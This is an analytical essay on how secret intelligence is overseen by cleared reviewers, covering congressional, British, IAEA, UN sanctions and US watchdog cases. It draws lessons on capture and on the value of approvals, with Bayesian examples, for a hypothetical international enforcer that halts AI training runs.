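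In November 2026 the House voted 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth back to a committee. One of the articles was about the boat strikes. Democrats will probably revive the articles when they take control, according to Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House*.

Senators may also be able to bargain over Trump's nomination of Gaiser as a judge. Talking Points Memo's *Why This Trump Lame-Duck Judicial Nomination Could be a Self-Own* recalls that in 2014 the Obama administration handed over a secret memo on drone strikes just before the Senate voted to make the memo's author a judge. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, blocked a committee vote on Gaiser on 18 November. But Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama* reports that Cornyn objected to Gaiser's weak ties to Texas and lack of trial experience, not to the opinion.

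Seeing the legal opinion on the boat strikes did not give Congress a right to see the next one. At a hearing in 2026, Kaine complained that the administration would not show any member its legal opinion on the war with Iran, which was then 92 days old. It had shown members its opinions on the boats and on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Rubio replied that officials had explained the reasoning and that he would ask about the document, according to the transcript in Mediaite's *Tim Kaine Tussles With Marco Rubio Over Iran War Justification*.

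A public lawsuit has come closer to getting the boat-strike opinion published. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reported that Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected two of the government's three grounds for withholding it on 30 September 2026. He found that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy", as quoted in *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) by the ACLU, one of the groups suing for it. That finding would make the opinion secret law in the strict sense. The third ground was that the opinion was confidential advice to the president, so Engelmayer asked who else had read it and why. On 27 October he gave the government 14 days to answer in private, according to Diario Libre's *Un juez de EE. UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026). The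 opinion was still classified in late November.

### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain's committee depends more on the government it oversees. Parliament created the Intelligence and Security Committee in 1994 and strengthened it in 2013. The prime minister nominates its nine members from both houses, Parliament approves them, and they choose their own chair. The committee does not set the agencies' budgets. Ministers can withhold some information from it, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports if publishing them would harm the agencies' work.

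These powers can delay or weaken an inquiry. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but he did not clear it before that December's election, and it appeared only in July 2020. The committee also examined Britain's part in the mistreatment of detainees after the September 2001 attacks. In 2018 it reported 232 cases in which British personnel continued to supply questions to foreign services when they knew of or suspected mistreatment. But it ended that inquiry early because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from.

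Members have sometimes resisted the government's influence. In July 2020 Johnson wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to chair the committee. Another Conservative, Julian Lewis, won the post with opposition votes, and the party suspended Lewis from its parliamentary group. The committee published the Russia report the following week.

The recent dispute concerns the committee's staff, who work for the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and includes some of the intelligence bodies the committee oversees. In May 2025 the chair, Lord Beamish, complained publicly that the department's control over staff and money threatened the committee's ability to do its job. The agencies had grown much faster than the committee's small office, and he wanted that office to move out of the department. Keeping it there may simplify vetting and secure storage, but it lets an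 organisation under scrutiny influence the size of the committee's staff. American committees hire their own staff, who were able to spend years on the CIA's files even while the agency was trying to have them prosecuted.

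## What happened when international bodies acted on secret intelligence?

Senators and special advocates read their own governments' secrets under their own countries' laws, but no international security clearance exists. Each state vets people by its own rules and decides which other states' vetting to trust. The members of NATO, the Western military alliance, agree on common standards, but each vets its own citizens. The United Nations has 193 members, many of which spy on one another, and a state is unlikely to show its best intelligence to someone just because a rival has vetted them.

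A state that wants an international body to act on its intelligence therefore tends to share it under originator control. It may brief the head of the body but not the staff, or show officials a document without leaving a copy. It may also forbid the body to pass any of the intelligence to the accused or to an outside reviewer.

The table sets out four cases in which international bodies used borrowed intelligence.

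| Case | Who supplied the intelligence | Who could test it | What the accused saw | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | The United States | Nuclear inspectors, partly against their own samples | The inspectors' findings and the two sites they wanted to visit | North Korea refused the inspection and later tested a bomb |
| Iran's alleged weapons studies, 2005–2015 | The United States and other states | Nuclear inspectors, sometimes without copies | Part of the material | The inspectors concluded that Iran had worked on a weapon, mostly before 2004 |
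| UN inspectors in Iraq, 1991–1998 | Several governments and the inspectors' own eavesdropping | A few inspectors, with foreign help | None of the intercepts | The inspectors left and their organisation lost its credibility |
| Security Council presentation, 2003 | The United States, partly from allies | Inspectors, when a claim named a place | The public presentation | The United States invaded and found no weapons stockpiles |

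### North Korea's waste sites

In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had, on one occasion, separated a small amount of plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Inspectors' samples did not fit this account. Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* explains that the results suggested undeclared plutonium, so the agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused the request.

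American satellites had photographed the sites. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, had the pictures shown in a closed session to its board of governors, which represents member states. According to an account from PNNL, a US government laboratory, they showed a waste area that the North Koreans had since covered with earth, grass and trees. The board had never before seen such a presentation about a member state, and it backed a special inspection.

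Most governors could not independently check where or when the satellites had taken the pictures. But the agency's suspicion had begun with its own samples. According to a 1993 IAEA statement, its staff had questioned North Korea about the inconsistencies since the previous summer, so North Korea knew the main accusation and had a chance to answer it. The board was also asking only for a visit, which could have exposed a mistake in the American intelligence.

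North Korea objected that the agency was relying on a hostile state's intelligence, and in March it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, as a letter in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993) records. North Korea suspended its withdrawal and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme, but the deal postponed the dispute over the waste sites.

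North Korea disabled the IAEA's seals and cameras in December 2002, according to the agency's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The test made the agency's early suspicion look reasonable, but it could not show how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992. Good evidence had persuaded the agency's board, but the board could not force North Korea to admit inspectors.

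### Iran's alleged weapons studies

In 2005, American officials briefed the IAEA on documents that reportedly came from a laptop in Iran. Common Dreams (2008) describes drawings for changing the nose cone of Iran's Shahab-3 missile, which the agency thought would make room for a nuclear warhead. Other papers concerned high-explosive detonators, a shaft apparently meant for nuclear tests, and uranium conversion. Other states later supplied more material. The agency called the activities in these documents the "alleged studies".

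ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, told its governors that by September 2008 the agency had made no substantive progress in resolving questions about the documents on Iran (ElBaradei, 2008, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*). Iran accepted that some details were correct, including the names of people and organisations, but maintained that all the documents were fakes.

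The states that had supplied the material would not let the agency give Iran copies of much of it. Agency staff had seen some documents but could not keep them. These limits make an accusation of forgery hard to settle. With the original files, Iranian officials might have shown that the supposed author of a letter had left his job before its date, but they might also have worked out who had leaked it. ElBaradei urged the supplying states to let the agency share more.

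The restriction gave Iran an excuse not to answer the allegations it had seen. The agency complained that Iran discussed the documents' style and format while avoiding their substance. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) disputes that complaint and attacks the agency for treating the material as credible. The agency did so because the documents were detailed, generally consistent, and seemed to come from several sources at different times. Their consistency would be weaker evidence if several intelligence services had relied on the same original source, and the agency might not have been able to rule that out.

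Some of the agency's staff had doubts. Common Dreams (2009) reported that the documents had caused a serious conflict inside the agency, and that its safeguards department had suspicions but no proof. Both articles are by a critic of the case against Iran, but the problem they raise is real, because outsiders could not examine the documents to decide which faction was right.

In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb before the end of 2003. Some work continued later, but the agency found no credible signs of it after 2009. It also concluded that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain technical skills. The board then closed this part of the Iran case, ten years after the American briefing.

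In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse. Iran called that archive a fake too, but many outside specialists who studied parts of it thought it confirmed an organised weapons programme. The sceptics were therefore probably wrong to suspect that the whole story was invented. The later evidence does not prove that every page from the laptop was genuine, and Iran had good reason in 2008 to ask for the documents.

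### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no spy planes or satellites. The United States flew a U-2 plane for it from Saudi Arabia and supplied satellite pictures, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Because Iraq was moving documents and equipment ahead of inspections, a few inspectors also began listening to the radios of Iraqi security units.

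Time reports that Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who led many of the inspections, persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide the scanners. Inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks, and the British deciphered the recordings. By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, was worried that an Iraqi search would expose the inspectors carrying this equipment.

Rolf Ekeus, Butler's predecessor, said the UN had controlled the programme. Ritter agreed about the early years but told a newspaper that the United States took it over in March 1998 with Butler's approval (article reposted by Global Policy Forum). He told Vest and Madsen (1999) that international staff then needed American clearances to take part. Vest and Madsen add that five English-speaking allies share clearances for this kind of intelligence. An inspector from any other country could therefore work for the UN body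 but not be allowed to check what its equipment was collecting.

An intercepted conversation about moving a truck might help inspectors find a hidden missile, but the same radios also carried information about Saddam Hussein's guards. In January 1999, Gellman (1999) reported in *The Washington Post* that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped collect intelligence used to undermine the Iraqi government. Some of that evidence was classified American information that had reached Annan through intermediaries.

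Two months later, Gellman (1999) described a separate American operation that had used UNSCOM as cover for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. US technicians hid antennas in equipment they installed for the inspectors to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains that these messages had nothing to do with UNSCOM's job. The Clinton administration had confirmed the earlier eavesdropping on coded radio traffic but would not comment directly on the hidden antennas.

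Arms Control Today judged that UNSCOM's credibility "may have been fatally undermined". Its inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never readmitted them. Iraq had obstructed inspections for years and had stopped cooperating before the newspaper reports, so the spying does not fully explain UNSCOM's collapse. But the reports supported Iraq's old complaint that the inspectors were spies.

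In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees rather than staff lent and paid by their governments. Blix, who ran it, accepted intelligence from states but refused to trade inspection findings for it. An AI enforcer whose members supplied its monitoring equipment would face the same problem as UNSCOM inside data centres, where a hidden device might copy commercial as well as government secrets.

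### The presentation of February 2003

UNMOVIC's inspectors had been working in Iraq for about ten weeks when US Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the Security Council on 5 February 2003. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite pictures and described informants' reports to argue that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Iraq's ambassador could reply at the meeting but could not question the informants.

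One of Powell's most important sources was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who supplied much of the material on mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence passed on his reports but refused to let American intelligence officers interview him before the war. Powell therefore presented the source as solid even though his own government had been unable to check his claims properly. The engineer admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

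Inspectors could test a claim if it named a place. On 8 February, an UNMOVIC team visited a site that Curveball had described and found a wall where he had said trucks drove through. A few days later, Blix told the Council that Powell's two pictures of trucks at a munitions depot, taken several weeks apart, could show routine activity. By then, UNMOVIC had made more than 400 inspections and found no weapons of mass destruction apart from a few empty chemical munitions.

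The IAEA also received documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger, a claim Powell had left out of his speech. Once agency staff had copies, they quickly noticed that one letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than a decade before its date. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic. Iran never had the same chance to check the laptop papers, which may have been genuine but might also have contained errors that only Iranians would notice.

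The inspectors' findings did not prove that Iraq was disarmed. Blix still reported that Iraq had not accounted for old stocks of chemical and biological agents, and he wanted more time. Powell's supporters could argue that a government skilled in deception would leave little for inspectors to find. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March without a new Council resolution authorising force. A large American search team later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles and had destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991.

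### How the UN punishes people on undisclosed grounds

The Security Council's terrorist sanctions are a closer precedent for an AI enforcer. They restrict named people and organisations, often based on intelligence, and an independent official can review each listing. A committee of the Council's 15 members keeps a list of people it associates with al-Qaida or Islamic State. A state proposes a name, and the committee adds it if no member objects. Every country must then freeze the person's assets and ban them from travelling.

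The committee publishes a short summary of its reasons but not its evidence. Charity & Security Network quotes a 2015 resolution under which the UN publishes only "publicly releasable" information after adding a name to its list, and then notifies the person's home country. Officials don't warn people before listing them because people who are warned might move their money.

In March 2026 the committee listed a Ugandan woman, alleging that she is a mediator in Islamic State's financing channels in central Africa. The public can read the allegation but not the intelligence behind it. In July the committee corrected her date of birth by just over seven years, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry* (2026). A mistake like that can mislead a bank checking its customers against the list.

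### The Kadi judgments

The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list in October 2001 on suspicion of financing al-Qaida. The European Union complied by freezing his money. Kadi denied the accusation and sued in the EU courts. In 2005, a lower court held that it had almost no power to question a Security Council decision.

In September 2008 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, disagreed. It ruled that it could review the European regulation that froze Kadi's money, although it could not remove his name from the UN list. It accepted that officials need not warn someone before a freeze, but they had to tell him the reasons afterwards and let him respond, which they had not done. The court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi but left it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

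The European Commission then obtained the UN committee's summary of reasons, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and kept his money frozen. He sued again. In July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that at least one reason for a listing must be specific and rest on a sufficiently solid factual basis. If secrecy prevented officials from showing Kadi the evidence, judges could examine it themselves and consider whether he could at least be told the gist. But the Commission had no evidence to show the judges, only the summary. The underlying intelligence belonged to whichever states had supplied it.

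The Commission and many European governments objected that such close review would put EU members in an impossible position, because the UN Charter obliges them to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The objection has some merit, since a European court can release money that every other country must still freeze. The judges replied that the UN's own procedures did not give listed people effective judicial protection. By the time of the ruling, Kadi no longer needed it in practice, because the UN committee had removed him from its list in October 2012 after a review by the UN's Ombudsperson.

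### What the Ombudsperson does

The Council created the Ombudsperson in December 2009, after the first *Kadi* judgment had put the whole sanctions system at risk in Europe. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, was the first Ombudsperson. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, took the post in 2022 (European Sanctions, *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed*, 2022).

A listed person petitions the Ombudsperson, who asks the relevant states for information and then questions the petitioner, preferably face to face. The Ombudsperson decides whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the person on the list. This is not an appeal against the original decision, so someone whom the committee listed by mistake can get off the list without a ruling that the listing was wrong.

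The Ombudsperson has no power to demand intelligence. By September 2024 the office had 22 standing arrangements and one ad hoc arrangement for access to classified information, according to *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024). An arrangement settles in advance what a state will share and how much of it the Ombudsperson may mention in a report. Most UN members have no such arrangement. In the two cases that finished during the six months before the letter, seven states had not replied to his questions.

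If a state withholds its evidence, the petitioner can be removed from the sanctions list. Malanjum expects states to answer the petitioner's case with more than the published summary, or at least to explain why the summary still justifies the sanctions. But the withheld evidence might include something that would clear the petitioner, and he would not know to look for it.

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays. If he recommends removing it, the sanctions end after 60 days unless all 15 committee members vote to keep them or a member has the question referred to the Security Council. A single government on the committee can prolong the delay by seeking a referral, and a permanent member might then use its veto in the Council. Neither the committee nor the Council overturned a recommendation in the office's first decade.

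One committee member can block a new listing, but under this rule one member alone cannot keep an existing listing in place after a recommendation to remove it. Similarly, an enforcer's halt order could expire unless its members unanimously overruled the reviewer.

By 26 September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions. The committee had decided 102 cases through the full process, granting 71 requests and denying 31. These decisions removed 66 individuals and 28 organisations from the list. The committee has since removed at least one more person this way, Hajjaj al-Ajmi, a Kuwaiti, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

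A success rate of 70% suggests that many listings failed an outsider's review. We can't infer from it how many of the people still listed belong there, because those with the best cases may be more likely to petition. Malanjum also thinks many listed people don't know the office exists. The rate has fallen. An earlier report to the UN Security Council (2019) counted 57 successes in 74 cases, so only 14 of the 28 cases decided between then and September 2024 succeeded. The Ombudsperson may have become more cautious, or the easier cases may have come first.

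The review takes a long time. Yassine Chekkouri's petition went to the committee in June 2023, and the committee removed him from the list in August 2024. Another petitioner waited about as long, and the committee kept that person on the list on the day Malanjum presented his report.

### Is the Ombudsperson independent?

Malanjum, one of the office's critics, says he still lacks full autonomy, though he acknowledges that the UN Secretariat, which employs the organisation's staff, increasingly lets him manage his own team. The office has no deputy to protect its staff from outside pressure when the top post is vacant. He reminded governments in his report not to try to "influence or coax" him towards a result, but did not say that any had. The UN's cash shortage has also disrupted travel for interviews with petitioners, which he considers critical to judging their credibility.

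Vacancies have affected the work before. A report to the UN Security Council (2018) gave the same totals as the one a year later, so no case went through the full process in between. The post was empty for about the first five months of that period.

In 2012 Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, made the more basic criticism that the office fell short of due process because it could only make recommendations, and the governments that had imposed the sanctions made the final decision. Defenders can answer that the committee has followed the office's recommendations in practice, and that states might share less intelligence with a court whose orders bound them. The first answer is stronger, while the second is plausible but untested, since nobody has tried giving the office binding powers.

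The Council has accepted some of the criticism. In June 2024 it called on the Secretariat to further strengthen the office's capacity and make arrangements for its independence. It also gave every petitioner the right to the Ombudsperson's report with only security-sensitive passages removed, instead of a summary. Malanjum welcomed that change but regretted that the Council had rejected several of his other proposals. The public still cannot read the reports. Malanjum suggested publishing edited versions when someone comes off the list, although he recognised that states might then tell him less.

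The office's mandate runs only until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. The Security Council, whose sanctions the office reviews, will decide whether to renew it.

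## How are small cleared bodies captured, and how much is their approval worth?

The UN's Ombudsperson reviews the Security Council's sanctions but depends on the Council to renew his mandate. The US surveillance court gets its facts from the Justice Department, and Britain's special advocates get their clearances from the government they argue against. Such dependence gives an agency a way to capture its overseer, but does not prove that it has done so.

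Suppose a panel of cleared reviewers has approved all of the enforcer's last 50 halt orders. A captured panel, which serves the enforcer's interests instead of checking it, would have that record, but an uncaptured panel might have it too.

### What looks like capture but isn't

Even a panel with no wish to please the agency may miss mistakes and abuses because it has too few staff or members. Fred Fleitz, a former CIA analyst who later worked for the House Intelligence Committee, recalled that only two of its staff monitored the CIA's budget (Johnson and Wieder, *Spooks on the Hill*, McClatchy, 2017). The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counter-terrorism programmes, had about eight staff in 2017, when it was running out of members. According to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017), disputes between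 the parties had also held up appointments under Presidents Bush and Obama.

The reviewers may also have studied the evidence and agreed with the enforcer, as most of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed with the bulk collection of phone records. Or the law may stop them from asking the important question, as it stopped the judges in the Oregon wind farm case from reviewing the security risk.

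One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask what would change the panel's decisions. More engineers might help a weak panel, and a wider remit would help one that the law restricts. Reviewers who honestly agree with the enforcer should change their minds if shown strong contrary evidence. A captured panel would keep approving orders despite any of these changes. Outsiders can rarely test this, so they have to look at how much influence the enforcer has over the panel.

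### How an agency gains influence

The simplest way for an agency to influence an overseer is to control what the overseer knows. Mieke Eoyang, another former House committee employee, told Johnson and Wieder that questioning officials was "like a game of 20 questions", because they answered only what a member had asked precisely. An official might say "We don't do that under that authority" when the agency was doing it under a different one. Congress's own auditors could have provided an independent check, but as of 2017 the intelligence committees had chosen not to let them examine intelligence programmes if this meant looking into sources and methods.

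Whoever grants clearances can also threaten to withdraw them. During the dispute over special advocate Rachel Toney's files, government lawyers discussed reporting her to the official responsible for her clearance. She won her argument about the evidence, but a lawyer whose career depends on a clearance might hesitate to start a similar dispute.

Control over appointments can be subtler, because it lets a government choose people who already agree with it and can approve its actions in good conscience. The oversight body is then captured even though none of its members has given in to pressure.

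Shared careers can have a similar effect. Johnson and Wieder found that more than a third of the two intelligence committees' professional staff between 2001 and 2017 had previously worked for intelligence agencies. The true share was probably higher, because they could not trace dozens of people through online profiles and public records. Former staff estimated the share at between half and nearly all for the periods they knew. Some staff later went back to an agency, and Eoyang worried that people would protect favourite programmes or contractors.

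There are still good reasons to hire insiders, who have clearances, understand the jargon and know where to look for problems. Daniel Jones, who led the Senate's investigation of CIA detention, was a former FBI analyst. Fleitz said that in 2009, years after he had left the CIA, one of its officials pressed him to accept the agency's analysis of Iran's nuclear programme. He was appalled, but still thought the oversight system generally worked. A former employer may therefore try to use the connection and fail. Many of the chip engineers able to review an AI enforcer's technical claims would likewise have worked for the enforcer or for the companies it regulates.

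There is less evidence about the effect of budgets. The Cabinet Office's control over the money and staff of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee probably slowed the committee, but there is no clear sign that it changed any particular finding. A small budget can still lead to capture if the overseer has to borrow analysts or equipment from the agency it oversees.

Approving a programme can also make an overseer share the blame for it. In 2009 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, supported an inquiry into the CIA's interrogations. Republicans replied that the agency had briefed her about them in September 2002. Pelosi said officials had told her then that they were not using waterboarding. She still wanted the inquiry, but the dispute shifted attention from the CIA's actions to what she had known. A reviewer who had allowed the enforcer to stop a valuable training run would face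 a similar problem if the informant turned out to be wrong, because she would have to admit her own mistake along with the enforcer's.

### Dismissals at the oversight board

In January 2025 the Trump administration told members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board by email to resign within two days or lose their jobs. It removed all three Democrats, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The board needs three members for a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

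Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* quotes their claim that the "sole purpose and sole result" of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and keep information from Congress and the public. On 21 May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton, formerly of the surveillance court, ruled that the board's independent design implied that its members could not be dismissed without cause, and ordered the government to reinstate both men.

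The federal appeals court in Washington suspended his order on 1 July. It thought the government would probably win, because a president can normally dismiss senior executive officials unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. The law creating the board does not expressly forbid dismissal. The court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

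In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the justices relied on the FTC's power to make regulations, decide cases and sue companies. The oversight board does none of these things, so its members can argue that the ruling does not cover them. But they also have to show that Congress meant to protect them from dismissal without cause.

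In November 2026, a lawyer for the privacy board's Democrats argued to three appeals judges that Congress had barred Trump from firing them. He pointed out that Congress had moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a crucial clause from its founding law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). No ruling is public yet.

Even a victory might not get the board working again. According to Walton, Felten could have stayed only until January 2026, while LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. If LeBlanc returned and Williams was still there, the board would have two members, one short of a quorum, unless the president filled another seat.

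The board has meanwhile kept publishing. Williams explained that in October 2024, while it had a quorum, the board adopted a policy that lets its professional staff release reports as long as one member remains. On 2 April 2026 the staff published a report on Section 702, which was due to expire that month. The report largely praised the programme's value, and Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes civil liberties groups' doubts about it.

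The praise may have been honest. The full board had also called Section 702 valuable in September 2023, but its majority of three Democrats had recommended that the surveillance court review searches for Americans' messages. Williams and the other Republican opposed this. The Trump administration later removed all three Democrats, which changed the board's balance even if Williams's views stayed the same, and left nobody who could write a dissent. This doesn't show that Trump dismissed them to get a friendlier report.

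### Dismissals of inspectors general

That same week in January, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside government departments, in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". Eight of them sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, previously the NSA's inspector general. Most of the others had worked in departments such as Agriculture and Education. Michael Horowitz, who had exposed the errors in the Carter Page applications, kept his job. The dismissals are therefore better evidence that a president can easily remove inspectors than of an effort to hide intelligence abuses.

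During his first term, Trump removed inspectors general with little explanation beyond a "loss of confidence". In 2022 Congress tried to make such dismissals harder by requiring presidents to give it 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law & Crime reported. Trump gave neither when he dismissed inspectors general in 2025.

Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that Trump had broken this law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors. If she had, he could have sent Congress the notice and dismissed them again a month later. She wrote that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). By then Trump had nominated new inspectors general for four of the eight departments and agencies.

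Reyes also paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for rulings without a trial, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The inspectors may still win other remedies, such as back pay. But money would not undo the effect on their successors, who know that a president can break the notice law and still remove them.

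These rulings concern American presidents and would not bind a treaty body. The enforcer's member states could give reviewers fixed terms and let an outside court decide whether to remove them. They would have to write this into the treaty, since the oversight board's members are still arguing about what Congress did not specify.

### Can outsiders check the overseers?

The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that cleared oversight moves the problem of trust without solving it. Citizens cannot judge a secret action, so they appoint someone to judge it for them. But that person must also work in secret to protect the agency's information, so citizens cannot tell whether their overseer asked hard questions or accepted whatever officials said. If they appointed a second overseer to check the first, they would have to trust the second.

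Letting overseers publish what they find would help, but Sagar thinks it would also let them release only the secrets that suit their party. When House Republicans published their memo about the Carter Page surveillance in 2018, readers could not compare it with the applications it criticised, because those were still secret. Sagar concludes that citizens sometimes have to rely on leaks, though he is uneasy about this because leakers and journalists are unelected and also choose what to reveal.

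Even if Sagar is right, oversight has some value, because a retired judge with nothing to gain from a halt order is usually more trustworthy than the officials who want it. But outsiders need some reason to believe she is independent, and her approval alone does not give them one.

Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004 and withdrew the government's main legal opinion permitting torture, is more optimistic. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that many overlapping watchers restrained American presidents after the September 2001 attacks. Government lawyers objected to some policies, inspectors general investigated others, and journalists and campaign groups exposed secrets in court and in the newspapers. None of them saw everything, but one might still catch a president who had got past another.

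Goldsmith took part in one example himself. In March 2004 he and other senior Justice Department officials refused to endorse parts of the NSA's warrantless surveillance, and President Bush stopped the agency's bulk collection of internet records. Their refusal forced the president to get a judge's permission to resume it. That July the surveillance court authorised the same kind of collection after hearing only from the government, and it continued for years.

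The book also came out a year before Edward Snowden's leaks. Judges and both intelligence committees already knew about the phone records programme, but it ended only after the public found out. This supports Goldsmith's belief in a wide network of watchers, since that network included journalists and public courts. The episode is less encouraging for an enforcer that only cleared insiders could examine. Overlapping watchers also help less if one person can remove several of them, as Trump did within a week in 2025.

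Margo Schlanger, a law professor who once ran the civil liberties office at the Department of Homeland Security, argues in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015) that agencies can become so absorbed in obeying legal rules that nobody asks whether a programme is a good idea. Lawyers ask whether the agency may collect the records, and compliance staff check that analysts follow the conditions. If both do this carefully, the programme can look well supervised even if its benefits don't justify the intrusion.

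The oversight board did ask this further question about the phone records in 2014, and found that the programme had little practical benefit. An AI enforcer's panel that was neither captured nor careless might still approve 50 orders to halt training runs because each run was above the computing limit, even though better training methods had made the limit pointless. Legal rules are still useful because a court can enforce them, whereas an official who merely thinks a programme unwise may have no way to stop it. Schlanger's argument implies that the enforcer would need someone to consider whether its policies are wise as well as whether it complies with the rules.

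### How much does one approval tell us?

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how much confidence an approval should add. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real overseer.

Suppose 80% of the enforcer's proposed actions are justified, and a reviewer approves 99% of those. The value of her approval then depends on how many unjustified actions she also approves. If she approves 90% of them, the chance that an approved action is justified is:

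(0.80 × 0.99) ÷ (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

If the reviewer sees 1,000 actions, she approves 792 of the 800 justified ones and 180 of the 200 unjustified ones. Of the 972 actions she approves, 792, or about 81%, are justified. An outsider would already have been 80% confident before her review that any given action was justified, so her approval adds about one percentage point.

A stricter reviewer might approve 20% of the unjustified actions, letting through 40 instead of 180. About 95% of the actions she approved would then be justified. Both reviewers treat justified actions the same way, so an outsider needs to know which kind of reviewer approved an action to judge how much the approval is worth.

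### Do three approvals help?

The enforcer could instead need approval from three reviewers, perhaps a judge, a technical inspector and a member of a legislative committee. Suppose each has a 30% chance of being captured, a captured reviewer approves every unjustified action, and an honest one approves 20% of them by mistake. Each reviewer then has a 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2), or 44%, chance of approving an unjustified action.

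If the reviewers are independent, the chance that all three approve the action is 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or about 8.5%. But the same government might appoint all three, so that they are either all captured or all honest. Then there is a 30% chance that they are captured and the action passes automatically, and a 70% chance that they are honest, in which case all three approve it by mistake 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time. The total chance of approval is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.008, or about 31%.

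Honest reviewers may not make their mistakes independently either. If all three read the same misleading summary, they may all believe it. In the worst case they always make the same mistake, and the chance that an unjustified action passes returns to 44%, as if there were only one reviewer.

The last column of the table again assumes that 80% of proposed actions are justified and that each reviewer approves 99% of those.

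| Reviewers | Chance that an unjustified action passes | Share of approved actions that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| One | 44% | 90% |
| Three, fully independent | 8.5% | 98% |
| Three, all captured or all honest | 31% | 93% |
| Three, all captured or all honest, who also make the same mistakes | 44% | 90% |

A third signature is therefore worth little if it comes from someone with the same employer and the same file. Extra reviewers would also block more justified actions (about 3% with three independent reviewers, compared with 1% with one) and would probably take longer. The delay could matter if the enforcer had only hours to stop a dangerous training run.

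### Why the approval rate isn't enough

Outsiders usually know only how often an overseer approves actions. In the first example, the lenient reviewer approved 972 of 1,000 actions, or 97.2%. A strict reviewer would have the same approval rate if about 97.7% of the actions she reviewed were justified. In that case, more than 99% of the actions she approved would be justified, compared with 81% for the lenient reviewer.

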